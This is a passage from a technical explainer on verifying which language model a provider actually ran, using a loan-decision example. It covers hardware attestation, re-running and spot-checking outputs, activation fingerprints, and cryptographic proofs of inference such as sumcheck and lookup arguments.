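The last row shows how much the software matters. According to Asad and Grunseid, bundling the commands and modifying the serving software reduced the loss on a single GPU to under 1%. They work for Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine and also reported the bad results. They did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start the protected system.

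A provider that already owns suitable GPUs could offer attestation using a few per cent of its capacity, far less than a cryptographic proof would require. The bigger obstacles are the engineering work and the need to let outsiders inspect the software.

### The chip maker, the firmware and the machine's owner

Attestation reduces the need to trust the provider's word, but it requires trust in the hardware. The chip maker could design a processor that leaks data, or certify a key that does not belong to a genuine chip. A commenter cited by InfoQ (2025) worries that a manufacturer holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under compulsion. Google both designs its TPUs and runs the service that uses them, so a user who distrusts Google gains little from its attestation.

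Firmware, the low-level software that controls the chips, can have flaws that let an attacker break the isolation or forge a report. Attestations usually cover the firmware, so once a flaw becomes public, the bank can refuse machines that have not installed the fix, as long as it keeps its list of accepted measurements up to date. It has no protection against undisclosed flaws.

When the provider owns the machines, the hardest problem is its physical access to them. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated attestation on widely used processors. Chip makers responded that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. This may reassure a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre and worries mainly about hackers or other tenants. It is much less reassuring to the bank, because the bank wants to check the provider, which can open its own servers whenever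 it likes.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic require the company running the machines to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's signing key. If that company is also the model provider, the bank is relying on a promise from the party it is trying to verify.

Attestation still makes cheating harder. To substitute a model, a dishonest provider would need to attack its own hardware instead of just changing a setting, and several employees might have to keep the secret. Few companies would risk that to save money on inference. But an attestation from the provider's own machines should not be the only evidence in a high-stakes dispute about whether the provider lied.

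Splitting control between companies would help. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the service would run on Google's machines, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Google holds the hardware, but Apple controls the software, and users' devices accept only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to defeat it. Apple also keeps an append-only record of every machine in the fleet. It said at launch that it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

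For the servers in its own data centres, Apple photographs the components before sealing each machine and has an outside observer monitor the checks made when the machine arrives. It also hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers, so an attacker who compromised one server could not direct a chosen person's requests to it. A model provider could adopt similar measures, or rent its machines from a cloud company with no stake in the disputed decisions.

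### Running an audit inside a TEE

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, propose "attestable audits", which would stop a provider from recognising the test cases or switching models afterwards. The auditor and the provider each check the TEE's attestation. The auditor then sends the TEE encrypted test questions and scoring software, and the provider sends its encrypted weights. The TEE runs the test without revealing the questions to the provider or the weights to the auditor. It publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring software.

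Later, a TEE serving customers loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the request, the reply, the model and its audit score. The applicant's lawyer could use this statement to show whether the model that recommended refusal was the one that passed the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, TEEs that at the time ran on CPUs without GPUs. They had to quantise the model to 4 bits because memory was limited. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

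| | In the TEE | Similar processor, no TEE | GPU, no TEE, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

With 500 questions, random error alone could move an accuracy score by about four percentage points, so the first two columns are not evidence that the TEE itself affected the results. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between the TEE and the GPU to quantisation and to differences in how much text the model could process at once.

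At the prices in the table, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for a processor without a TEE. At 200 tokens per reply, generating the replies for the 2,740-case fairness audit described earlier would take about three and a half days and cost about $32, which is slow but affordable for an annual audit. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, and the slowdowns measured on the H100 and B200 suggest it could be even lower.

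The design lets a provider audit a quantised version of a model and serve the original, with a signed statement that the quantised version was made from the original. That statement does not show that the two behave alike, and a small change in the output probabilities could change the result in borderline loan cases. Auditing the exact version that customers use would be safer.

The bank's own instructions are another gap, because the score covers only the model. The auditor could add them to the test software, but would have to repeat the audit whenever the bank changed them. The loan officer's judgement would still be outside the TEE.

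To avoid depending on one chip maker, the parties could repeat the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, and each party could rely on the result it trusts most. But every TEE would hold a copy of the weights and test questions, and an attacker would need to break only one TEE to leak them.

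## Re-running and spot-checking the computation

Someone who holds the weights can check a reply afterwards by running the same model on the same input and comparing the results, whereas a TEE has to produce its evidence while the model is running. Re-running the model doesn't depend on the chip maker's honesty, but it requires a trustworthy checker with the weights, the loan file and a suitable machine.

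### Who could repeat the run

The bank could hire any competent laboratory to repeat the run if it used an open model, but fewer parties could do so if the model is secret. The provider's own staff could repeat the run to help find bugs, but this would not convince the applicant. A cloud company that already hosts the model could also do it, as could an auditor or a court's expert working in a secure room at the provider. The applicant could not do it herself, but she could ask a court to appoint someone.

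The checker needs the exact weights the provider was serving on the day of the decision, so the provider has to keep old versions. If the provider published a commitment to those weights beforehand, the checker can confirm that it received the right copy.

Checking a reply is often three to five times as fast as generating it, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). A model writes one token at a time because each depends on the ones before, but a checker already has the whole reply and can process every position at once.

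### Why the same model gives different numbers

A re-run often doesn't match the original exactly, even when both were done honestly, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

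A GPU splits each long sum into parts, adds the parts in parallel and combines the results. The split depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). The bank's request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model produced 80 different replies across 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it was set to always choose the most probable token.

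### What identical results cost

A provider can force its chips to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab did this in 2025 and lost about 20% of its throughput. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed in 2026 that its software for the V4 models does the same with minimal overhead.

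Cankaya argues that providers can avoid even this overhead by keeping better records. Two widely used, unmodified inference programs gave identical results on repeated runs as long as the chip type, software versions, weights, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exceptions were some quantised models whose software added partial results in whatever order they finished.

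Most of these conditions rarely change, so the main extra work is recording the batch size, which is one whole number for each step. The log of the loan decision would need these details as well as the nine items listed earlier.

The checker may not need the same chips that ran the model. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of a small Qwen model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. The program doesn't yet cover other makers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Most leading models are of this type.

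### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

If the provider has not kept such records, the checker has to decide how much difference to tolerate. This is harder because the model's words are chosen at random, so a provider can blame any surprising word on chance. Karvonen and colleagues' first method, Token-DiFR, removes that excuse by repeating the same random draw.

Most modern inference software draws a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total:

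*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature (which controls how random the output is), and *g*ᵢ is the random number. The software generates these random numbers from a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them.

Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4. Their logarithms, −0.51 and −0.92, can serve as the scores. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.20 and 0.90 and the temperature is 1, the totals are −0.31 and −0.02. The correct output of this run is "approve", even though "refuse" was more likely. If the provider returned "refuse", the checker measures the gap between the token it expected and the one it received:

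*δ* = −0.02 − (−0.31) = 0.29

When the tokens match, the gap is zero. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.15, so a gap of 0.29 at the deciding word would be suspicious. It would not be proof, because an honest 200-token reply has a fair chance of containing a gap above 0.15, most likely where the model's top tokens have similar probabilities.

The bank should choose the seed, or the provider should commit to one before it sees the application. Otherwise the provider could try seeds until the model refused. If the probability of refusal were 0.6, this would take fewer than two attempts on average.

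The checker judges a service as a whole by capping the largest gaps, averaging all the gaps over many tokens and comparing the result with averages from honest runs on several types of hardware. More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly. The table shows how well the method detected four faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models tested. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The scores count only thresholds that raise false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches.

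| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate values quantised to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the checker used the same hardware and software as the provider, the method could detect even the temperature change within a few thousand tokens. The bank could easily collect that many from a week of decisions, but the applicant has only one reply of a few sentences. At 100 tokens, the method scored only 0.79 on 4-bit quantisation.

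The results also depend on which inference programs count as honest. For this Qwen model, a second widely used program differed from the reference about as much as 8-bit quantisation of the stored values did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main honest group, but a checker who included it would probably miss that kind of quantisation.

A November 2025 test of the method used about 500,000 tokens from each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. The temperature was zero, which removes the random draw and the need for a seed. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore means that the output differs from the checker's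 reference, but not necessarily that the model is worse.

A dishonest provider could pass this version of the test by serving the genuine model only when the temperature is zero. To check ordinary traffic, the checker needs the seed and the provider's exact method of sampling tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

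### Comparing internal values

A quantised model usually chooses the same token as the original, so matching tokens are weak evidence of which model ran. The two models' activations, the numbers they compute internally, differ slightly even when the tokens match. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares these activations.

For each token, the model produces a list of activations, *a*, with 4,096 or more entries in a modern language model. Sending them all would be cumbersome, so the provider multiplies the list by a random matrix *P* that reduces it to a few numbers:

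*f* = *Pa*

The checker does the same with its own activations, *â*, and measures the distance between the two results, ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖. These random projections approximately preserve distances, so if the full lists are far apart, the short ones usually are too. On the same Qwen model and with the same limit on false alarms, this method detected 4-bit quantisation perfectly with four tokens and 8-bit quantisation of the stored values almost perfectly with 16. The applicant's single reply is therefore long enough to check, if the provider saved the fingerprint at the time.

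TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025, has the same purpose. The provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer and encodes them compactly. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect quantisation when it uses its single threshold for all models. Even with better thresholds, it needed more data than their own method, Activation-DiFR, to reach the same accuracy. In the hardest comparison, TOPLOC used 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR used 7.25. The difference would hardly matter to a bank, since a 200-token reply would need 6.4 kilobytes with TOPLOC and 1.5 with Activation-DiFR.

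A more serious weakness of both methods is that they don't check how the provider chose the words. An employee could write the refusal by hand, run the correct model over that text and save a perfect fingerprint. A provider trying to save money gains nothing from this, because it still has to run the expensive model, but one that wants a particular answer can get away with it. A checker worried about both kinds of cheating should also compare the tokens under a shared seed.

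### Opening random paths through the model

So far the checker has had to run the whole model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, describe a way to check only a small part of the computation. It relies on the fact that a model computes its activations in layers, each from the one before:

*a*ⱼ = *φ*(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

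Each activation *a*ⱼ is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, passed through a simple function *φ*. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ are the model's own. The protocol has five steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights before it receives any requests.
2. It runs the bank's request and sends the reply with a commitment to all the activations, in the form of a Merkle root.
3. The checker sends a random challenge. This selects one activation in the output layer, then one of those that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
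4. The provider opens the commitments for every activation on this path, all the activations that feed into them and the connecting weights.
5. The checker recomputes each activation on the path and confirms that the path starts from the bank's actual input.

The provider must commit before it learns the path, or it could falsify everything outside it. The checker follows a whole path because scattered checks would often miss a substitution. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, the average difference was 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last, so a check near the input might find almost nothing wrong.

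Using the same machine and model (Llama-2-7B), they compared their protocol with zkLLM, which produces a cryptographic proof of the full computation. The figure for zkLLM's proof size comes from the zkLLM paper.

| | Path opening | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra work | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388.3 seconds to prove |
| Data sent | 1.7 MB, or about 3.4 MB if the checker has no copy of the weights | 183 kB |
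| Checker's work | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

Committing took about 1/67,000 of the time that zkLLM needed for a proof, but the guarantee is much weaker. A cryptographic proof has soundness, meaning that a false statement passes only with a tiny, stated probability. Path opening relies instead on the assumption, called trace separation, that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their activations also differ in enough places for a random path to reveal it. If this holds, a provider that ran a different model and committed to that model's activations would fail the check.

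The evidence for this assumption is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations that fitted the genuine weights but led to a false output. None of their attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded, though a better attack may exist. Their most effective attack left an average difference of only 0.031 along one path, so the checker's allowance for rounding would have to be smaller than that.

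A provider that changes very little is the hardest to catch. Suppose it falsifies one activation in a layer of 4,096 to turn an approval into a refusal. A random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that activation. The checker would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of detection, and checking them would reveal about 95% of the weights leading into that layer. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating by language model providers as an open problem.

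Even one path reveals some of the weights, so providers that keep their models secret may refuse to use the protocol. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof for the path alone, which should take much less computation than one for the whole model.

The provider must also be able to open the path on request. In the Llama test, the commitment for a single request covered about 50 million numbers, or roughly 100 MB at two bytes each. Few providers would store that for months in case an applicant complained. They could instead store only the commitment and recompute the activations later, but the results would have to match exactly, which again requires a record of the hardware, software and batch size.

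### Letting two providers check each other

If two companies can run the model, a referee can settle a disagreement between them with very little computation. Suppose the provider says the correct output is "refuse" and a cloud company with the same weights says "approve". Both companies number the steps of the computation in the same order. At every step, each company commits to its result and a hash of all its earlier results.

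In an eight-step computation, the companies start from the same input and disagree at step 8. The referee asks both to reveal their results and hashes for step 4. If these match, the companies agreed on everything up to that point, so the referee checks step 6. If step 6 differs, the referee checks step 5. If step 5 matches, the first disagreement is at step 6, and the referee recomputes that step from values both companies have already accepted. Each question halves the range, so a computation with a billion steps needs about 30 questions.

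Anchuri and colleagues prove that the referee always accepts the correct claim if at least one company is honest. Some blockchain systems, such as Arbitrum and Optimism, already settle disputes this way. The referee needs a trustworthy commitment to the weights, but doesn't need all the weights or a powerful computer.

The method detects nothing if the two companies collude or run the same faulty software, because their results will match. Two honest companies must also get identical numbers, or the referee will find their first rounding difference and wrongly reject one of them.

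### Hiding test tokens in the request

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a provider run a model without seeing the customer's input. One method, secure multi-party computation, divides the data among several computers so that no single one can read it. A provider that can't read the request also can't tell which parts of it are a test.

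In the first protocol, the bank inserts three test tokens at random positions in the loan file. It also sends settings that stop the test tokens and the rest of the file from influencing each other. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, so it runs the model on everything and returns the scores for each position. The bank then compares the test tokens' scores with correct values that a trusted party prepared earlier.

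With a 100-token file, the provider has a 1 in 176,851 chance of guessing all three positions. If it instead skipped half the tokens at random, it would pass only about one time in eight. Skipping a single random token would save almost nothing, but the provider would still pass about 97% of the time, and the skip might spoil the reply.

In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, the comparison clearly separated rounding differences from changes to the model. Rounding moved the scores by a total of at most about 11, while a single step of further training moved them by at least 471 and quantising the models to 8 bits moved them by at least 3,499. A checker could therefore set the threshold at 15 or 20 and rarely make a mistake.

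The test tokens add little computation, but the privacy method adds a lot. Pal and colleagues estimate that a second version of their protocol would be about 15 times as fast as the leading zero-knowledge system on Llama-2-7B. They describe zero-knowledge systems as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, so their protocol may still be hundreds of times slower. It makes most sense for a bank that already uses this kind of privacy method. The protocol assumes that the weights are public, and it needs a further check on how the provider drew each word from the scores.

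### How much random checks reveal

Nobody needs to check every reply to catch a provider that substitutes models regularly. Suppose it substitutes a share *q* of requests, a checker selects a share *c* at random, and each check of a substituted reply exposes the provider. After *n* requests, the probability of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − *qc*)*ⁿ*

If the provider sends substitute replies to 10% of requests and the checker selects 1% of requests, *qc* is 0.001. After 10,000 requests, the probability of catching at least one substitute is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. The checker examines about 100 replies, of which about ten are substitutes. If each check had a 50% chance of recognising a substitute, the probability would still be 99.3%.

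The chance of catching misreported records depends on the number of checks, not the size of the service. As with the rare failures in the earlier audit, about 3,000 checks are usually enough to catch a provider that misreports one record in 1,000. Cankaya estimates that a few dozen ordinary server processors could run that many checks in a day for inputs of typical length, even while imitating a GPU's rounding. The provider should commit to its records before it learns which requests the checker has selected.

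Random checks can also make cost-cutting unprofitable. If each substitution saves the provider one cent and 1% of replies are checked, a penalty above $1 for each detected substitute will cost the provider more on average than it saves. Losing customers would probably cost it far more. But penalties will not prevent a bug that nobody has noticed, and they may not deter someone with a strong reason to alter one particular decision.

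At the same 1% rate, there is a 99% chance that nobody checked the applicant's decision. If the provider altered only her reply among 10,000 requests, the checks would have a 1% chance of exposing it, because only a check on her own request could reveal the change. Checking 10% of requests would raise that chance to 10%, but would require ten times as much recomputation.

An applicant would benefit more from a right to demand a check when she complains. Few applicants will complain, so a provider could repeat every disputed run, and it could not know in advance which decisions would be disputed. But it would have to keep the request, the seed, the fingerprint, the record of hardware and software, and the weights until the deadline for complaints has passed.

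## How a cryptographic proof of inference works

Only someone with the weights can re-run a model, so the bank and the applicant depend on an expert to whom the provider agrees to give access. With a cryptographic proof, the provider acts as the prover, doing extra computation to produce a file that anyone can check against a public commitment to the weights. The verifier doesn't need the weights and could be the bank, the applicant's lawyer or a court.

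### What the provider proves

In the loan case, the provider would prove this statement: "I know weights matching this commitment which, on this input, give this output under this stated procedure." In symbols, it knows a set of weights *W* for which

Commit(*W*) = *c* and *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*) = *y*

Here *c* is the published commitment, *x* the text the bank sent, *r* the seed for the random draw, *y* the reply and *F* the procedure. The verifier has all of these but not *W*.

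The words "I know" are essential because a proof that suitable weights merely exist would be worthless. A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so an enormous number of other weight sets share the same *c*, although nobody can find one. For almost any reply, some of those sets would produce it, so the provider has to show that it has suitable weights.

The procedure *F* must specify every detail of the computation. Ordinary inference does not, because its rounding depends on the chips and on how busy the server is. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore defines an integer version of the model in which the inputs determine all rounding and every choice of word. The provider has to serve this version, or the proof will not match the reply.

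The statement also has to cover where the reply ends. Suppose the model writes "Refuse, unless the applicant can supply a recent payslip." Without a stopping rule, the provider could cut the reply after the first word and truthfully prove that the model produced "Refuse". Solberg's statement also requires the seed to be computed from the commitment, the prompt, the settings and a random number that the bank sends. This prevents the provider from choosing the seed, though it could still decline to answer until the bank sends a number that gives a reply it likes.

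The verifier must get the commitment from a source the provider cannot alter, such as a public registry. It must also get a hash of *F*'s constants from such a source, because a provider that could choose those constants could change the computation.

### Completeness, soundness, zero knowledge and succinctness

A proof system is complete if the verifier accepts whenever the statement is true and the prover follows the protocol. If completeness fails, the bank may receive a correct reply with no valid proof. Solberg's integer model, for example, is undefined when an intermediate value grows too large, so an honest provider then has to abort.

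Soundness means that, whatever the prover does, the verifier has at most a tiny, stated probability of accepting a false statement. Most practical systems are what cryptographers call arguments, which means they are sound only against provers with realistic computing power, because anyone who could break the underlying cryptography could forge a proof.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal definition uses a simulator, a program with only the public information. If the simulator can produce fake proofs that nobody can distinguish from real ones, real proofs can't contain anything useful about the weights. The simulator doesn't break soundness, because the definition lets it fix the verifier's random choices in advance, which a real prover can't do.

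Some proof systems don't keep the model's weights secret. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a few random pieces of the encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a customer could reconstruct the whole model. The system therefore suits only models whose weights are already public.

A zero-knowledge proof also does not hide everything, despite its name. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic's prototype FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Wang (2026) points out in *NanoZK* that the provider still reads the prompt, so the proof does not hide the loan file from the provider.

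A succinct proof is much smaller than the computation, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation. Lean's *ArkLib* describes both properties as typical of SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). A zkSNARK is a SNARK that is also zero-knowledge.

### Checking a matrix product without computing it

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the standard way takes *n*³ multiplications, and a verifier that repeated them all would do as much computation as the original multiplication required.

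The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a cheaper check. To test whether *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

The verifier multiplies *B* by *r* first, which gives another list, and then multiplies *A* by that list, so it never has to multiply one matrix by another. Each of the three products in the check takes *n*² multiplications, for a total of 3*n*². For *n* = 4,096, this is about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

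Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover reports the last entry as 51. The verifier picks *r* = (10, 3), then computes *Br* = (68, 94) and *A*(*Br*) = (256, 580). Multiplying the prover's matrix by *r* gives (256, 583) instead, so the verifier rejects the prover's matrix.

The verifier would have missed the wrong entry only if the second number in *r* had been 0. If the verifier draws each number at random from 0 to 96, the chance of this is 1 in 97. The chance of missing any false product is at most 1 in 97, because whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of the number that multiplies a wrong entry can cancel the error.

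*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a related identity built from powers of a single random number. For an *a* × *n* matrix times an *n* × *b* matrix, this reduces the number of constraints in the proof from the order of *anb* to the order of *an* + *nb*. For a 200-token input and a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the number falls from about 3.4 billion to about 18 million.

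Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, but one holds the secret weights and the others may hold intermediate results the verifier has never seen.

### Sumcheck

Sumcheck lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a very long sum without the verifier adding up the terms. It grew out of complexity theory in the early 1990s. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces this history up to today's SNARKs.

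The arithmetic is done modulo a prime number *p*, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. Modulo 97, for example, 116 becomes 19. These remainders form a finite field, in which no rounding occurs. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, just as two different straight lines meet at no more than one. If a prover sends the wrong polynomial, checking it at a randomly chosen point will therefore almost always reveal the error.

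In a small example, the prover claims that *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + 3*xy* + 1, computed modulo 97, sums to 11 over all four combinations of *x* and *y* in {0, 1}.

1. The prover adds up the *y* values but leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 7*X* + 2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, 5, and computes 7 × 5 + 2 = 37. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 37.
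3. The prover sends *g*(5, *Y*), which is 15*Y* + 11. The verifier checks that 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The verifier picks another challenge, 7, and computes 15 × 7 + 11 = 116, which is 19 modulo 97. It then calculates *g*(5, 7) for itself, also gets 19, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. It can't send 7*X* + 2, because the values of that polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so it might send 8*X* + 2 instead. The two lines agree only at *X* = 0. At the challenge 5, the prover's line gives 42 but the true value is 37, so the prover has to defend another false claim. It might send 20*Y* + 11, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 42. At the challenge 7 this gives 151, or 54 modulo 97, but *g*(5, 7) is 19, so the verifier rejects the claim.

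A false claim goes undetected only if a challenge lands where the prover's false line crosses the true one. The probability of this is at most 1/97 in each of the two rounds, so it is at most 2/97, or about 2%, overall.

The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the challenge. If it had known that the second challenge would be 7, it could have sent 37*Y* + 51. Modulo 97, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 42, and its value at 7 is 19, so it would have passed both checks.

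The verifier could have added up four terms directly, but the protocol saves work on larger sums. Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms needs only 30 rounds. As a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* explains, the verifier evaluates the polynomial at one random point instead of adding up all the terms.

In general, with *n* variables and degree at most *d* in each, a false claim passes with probability at most *nd*/|*F*|, where |*F*| is the number of elements in the field. Real systems use fields with far more than 97 elements. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate that their longest sumcheck has 23 rounds with polynomials of degree 4. The bound is therefore 92/|*F*|, which is less than 2⁻²⁴⁸ in their field. Solberg stores the model's values in a field of about two billion elements, because smaller numbers make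 the arithmetic faster, but draws the sumcheck challenges from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements.

### Turning a matrix product into a sum

Each entry of the matrix product *C* = *AB* is found by multiplying each entry in a row of *A* by the matching entry in a column of *B* and adding the results. A proof can cover all the entries of *C* at once by treating each matrix as a polynomial.

In the example above, *g* takes the values 1, 1, 3 and 6 when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, and it is the only polynomial linear in each variable that does. Likewise, for every list of 2*ⁿ* numbers, exactly one such polynomial in *n* variables takes those values when the variables are 0 or 1. The polynomial also has values everywhere else. For example, *g* is 19 at (5, 7).

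Let *Ã*, *B̃* and *C̃* be the polynomials for the three matrices. The verifier picks random points *u* and *v* to take the place of a row number and a column number. If *AB* = *C*, then

*C̃*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ *Ã*(*u*, *k*) *B̃*(*k*, *v*)

where *k* runs over the shared dimension. Choosing *v* at random has the same effect as multiplying by Freivalds' random list. If *C* is wrong in even one entry, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

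The right-hand side is a sum, so the prover uses sumcheck. With a shared dimension of 4,096, or 2¹², this takes 12 rounds, and the prover sends a quadratic polynomial in each. At the end, the verifier needs only one value of *Ã* and one of *B̃*, and it hasn't had to read either matrix.

### Lookup tables for softmax and other non-linear steps

A field offers only addition and multiplication (with their inverses, subtraction and division), but a language model also needs exponentials and square roots. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, is the best-known example:

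softmax(*z*)ᵢ = *e*^*zᵢ* / Σⱼ *e*^*zⱼ*

Proof systems handle the exponential with a public table of inputs and outputs. Solberg's version subtracts each score from the highest one, looks up the exponential in units of 1/1,024, and divides by the total. If two scores differ by 1, the table gives 1,024 for the higher score, whose difference is 0, and 377 for the lower score, whose difference is 1. The total is 1,401, so the proportions are 73.1% and 26.9%, which match the exact answer to one decimal place.

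The prover then has to show that every input and output it used is a row of the table. A common method, LogUp, first combines each pair into one number, *a* = input + *β* × output, where *β* is a random challenge. The prover states how many times, *m*, it used each row *t* of the table, and the verifier checks at a random point *Z* that

Σᵢ 1/(*Z* − *a*ᵢ) = Σₜ *m*ₜ/(*Z* − *t*)

If the prover claimed that the exponential for a difference of 1 was 500, the left side would contain a fraction that no row of the table could match, and the two sides would differ at almost every *Z*. Both sides are long sums, so the prover can prove their values with more rounds of sumcheck.

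The method can miss a false pair that is used too many times. Modulo 97, using the same false pair 97 times adds 97/(*Z* − *a*) to the left side, which is 0. Solberg's field is small enough for this to be a danger, because a 16,384-token input to a model with 32 billion weights needs about 700 billion lookups. The system therefore splits the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰, about half the size of the field, so that no pair can repeat often enough to cancel out.

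Using remainders also lets a dishonest prover swap one number for another. Since 100 and 3 are the same modulo 97, the prover could replace a score of 100 with a score of 3 and still satisfy every equation. The proof must therefore show that each number is small enough not to wrap around, and systems often use lookup tables for this too.

Sometimes the prover can supply an answer that is hard to compute but easy to check. To prove that the square root of 50, rounded down, is 7, it only has to show that 7² ≤ 50 < 8². *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* uses this method for normalisation, the step that rescales the values in each layer.

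The random choice of words also becomes integer arithmetic. Suppose "refuse" has a probability of 0.6 and "approve" 0.4. Solberg's procedure gives the most likely token a weight of 4,096, so "approve" gets 2,731 and the total is 6,827. If the seed produces a random number 70% of the way through its range, the draw is 4,778. This is beyond the first 4,096 values, which belong to "refuse", so the only reply the provider can prove is "approve".

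### Chaining the layers back to the committed weights

The verifier needs to know that each layer took the previous layer's output as its input, computed its own output correctly, and used the committed weights. Many systems check this layer by layer, working backwards from the model's reply.

Suppose the model's last step multiplies *A*, the output of the previous layer, by *B*, a weight matrix. Sumcheck reduces the verifier's question about the result to one value of *Ã* and one of *B̃*. The value of *Ã* becomes the claim that the prover must establish for the previous layer, using another sumcheck. This repeats back to the first layer, whose input comes from the bank's own text, which the verifier has. One claim about each weight matrix remains.

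The provider supports those claims with a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove the value of *B̃* at one point without publishing *B*. To build one kind of polynomial commitment, the provider first treats *N* weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at 2*N* points and puts the results in a Merkle tree. Two different polynomials with *N* coefficients agree at fewer than *N* points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the 2*N* values.

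The prover opens the commitment by repeatedly combining neighbouring entries, using random challenges, until the list shrinks to the claimed value. The verifier checks random positions, 153 for each block of weights in Solberg's system. To reach a false value, the prover would have to deviate from the committed list in a large share of positions, and 153 random checks are very unlikely to miss that. The path-opening protocol described earlier had no such encoding, so it could easily miss one false activation in a layer of 4,096.

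The prover commits to its intermediate values in the same way, before it learns the challenges that will test them.

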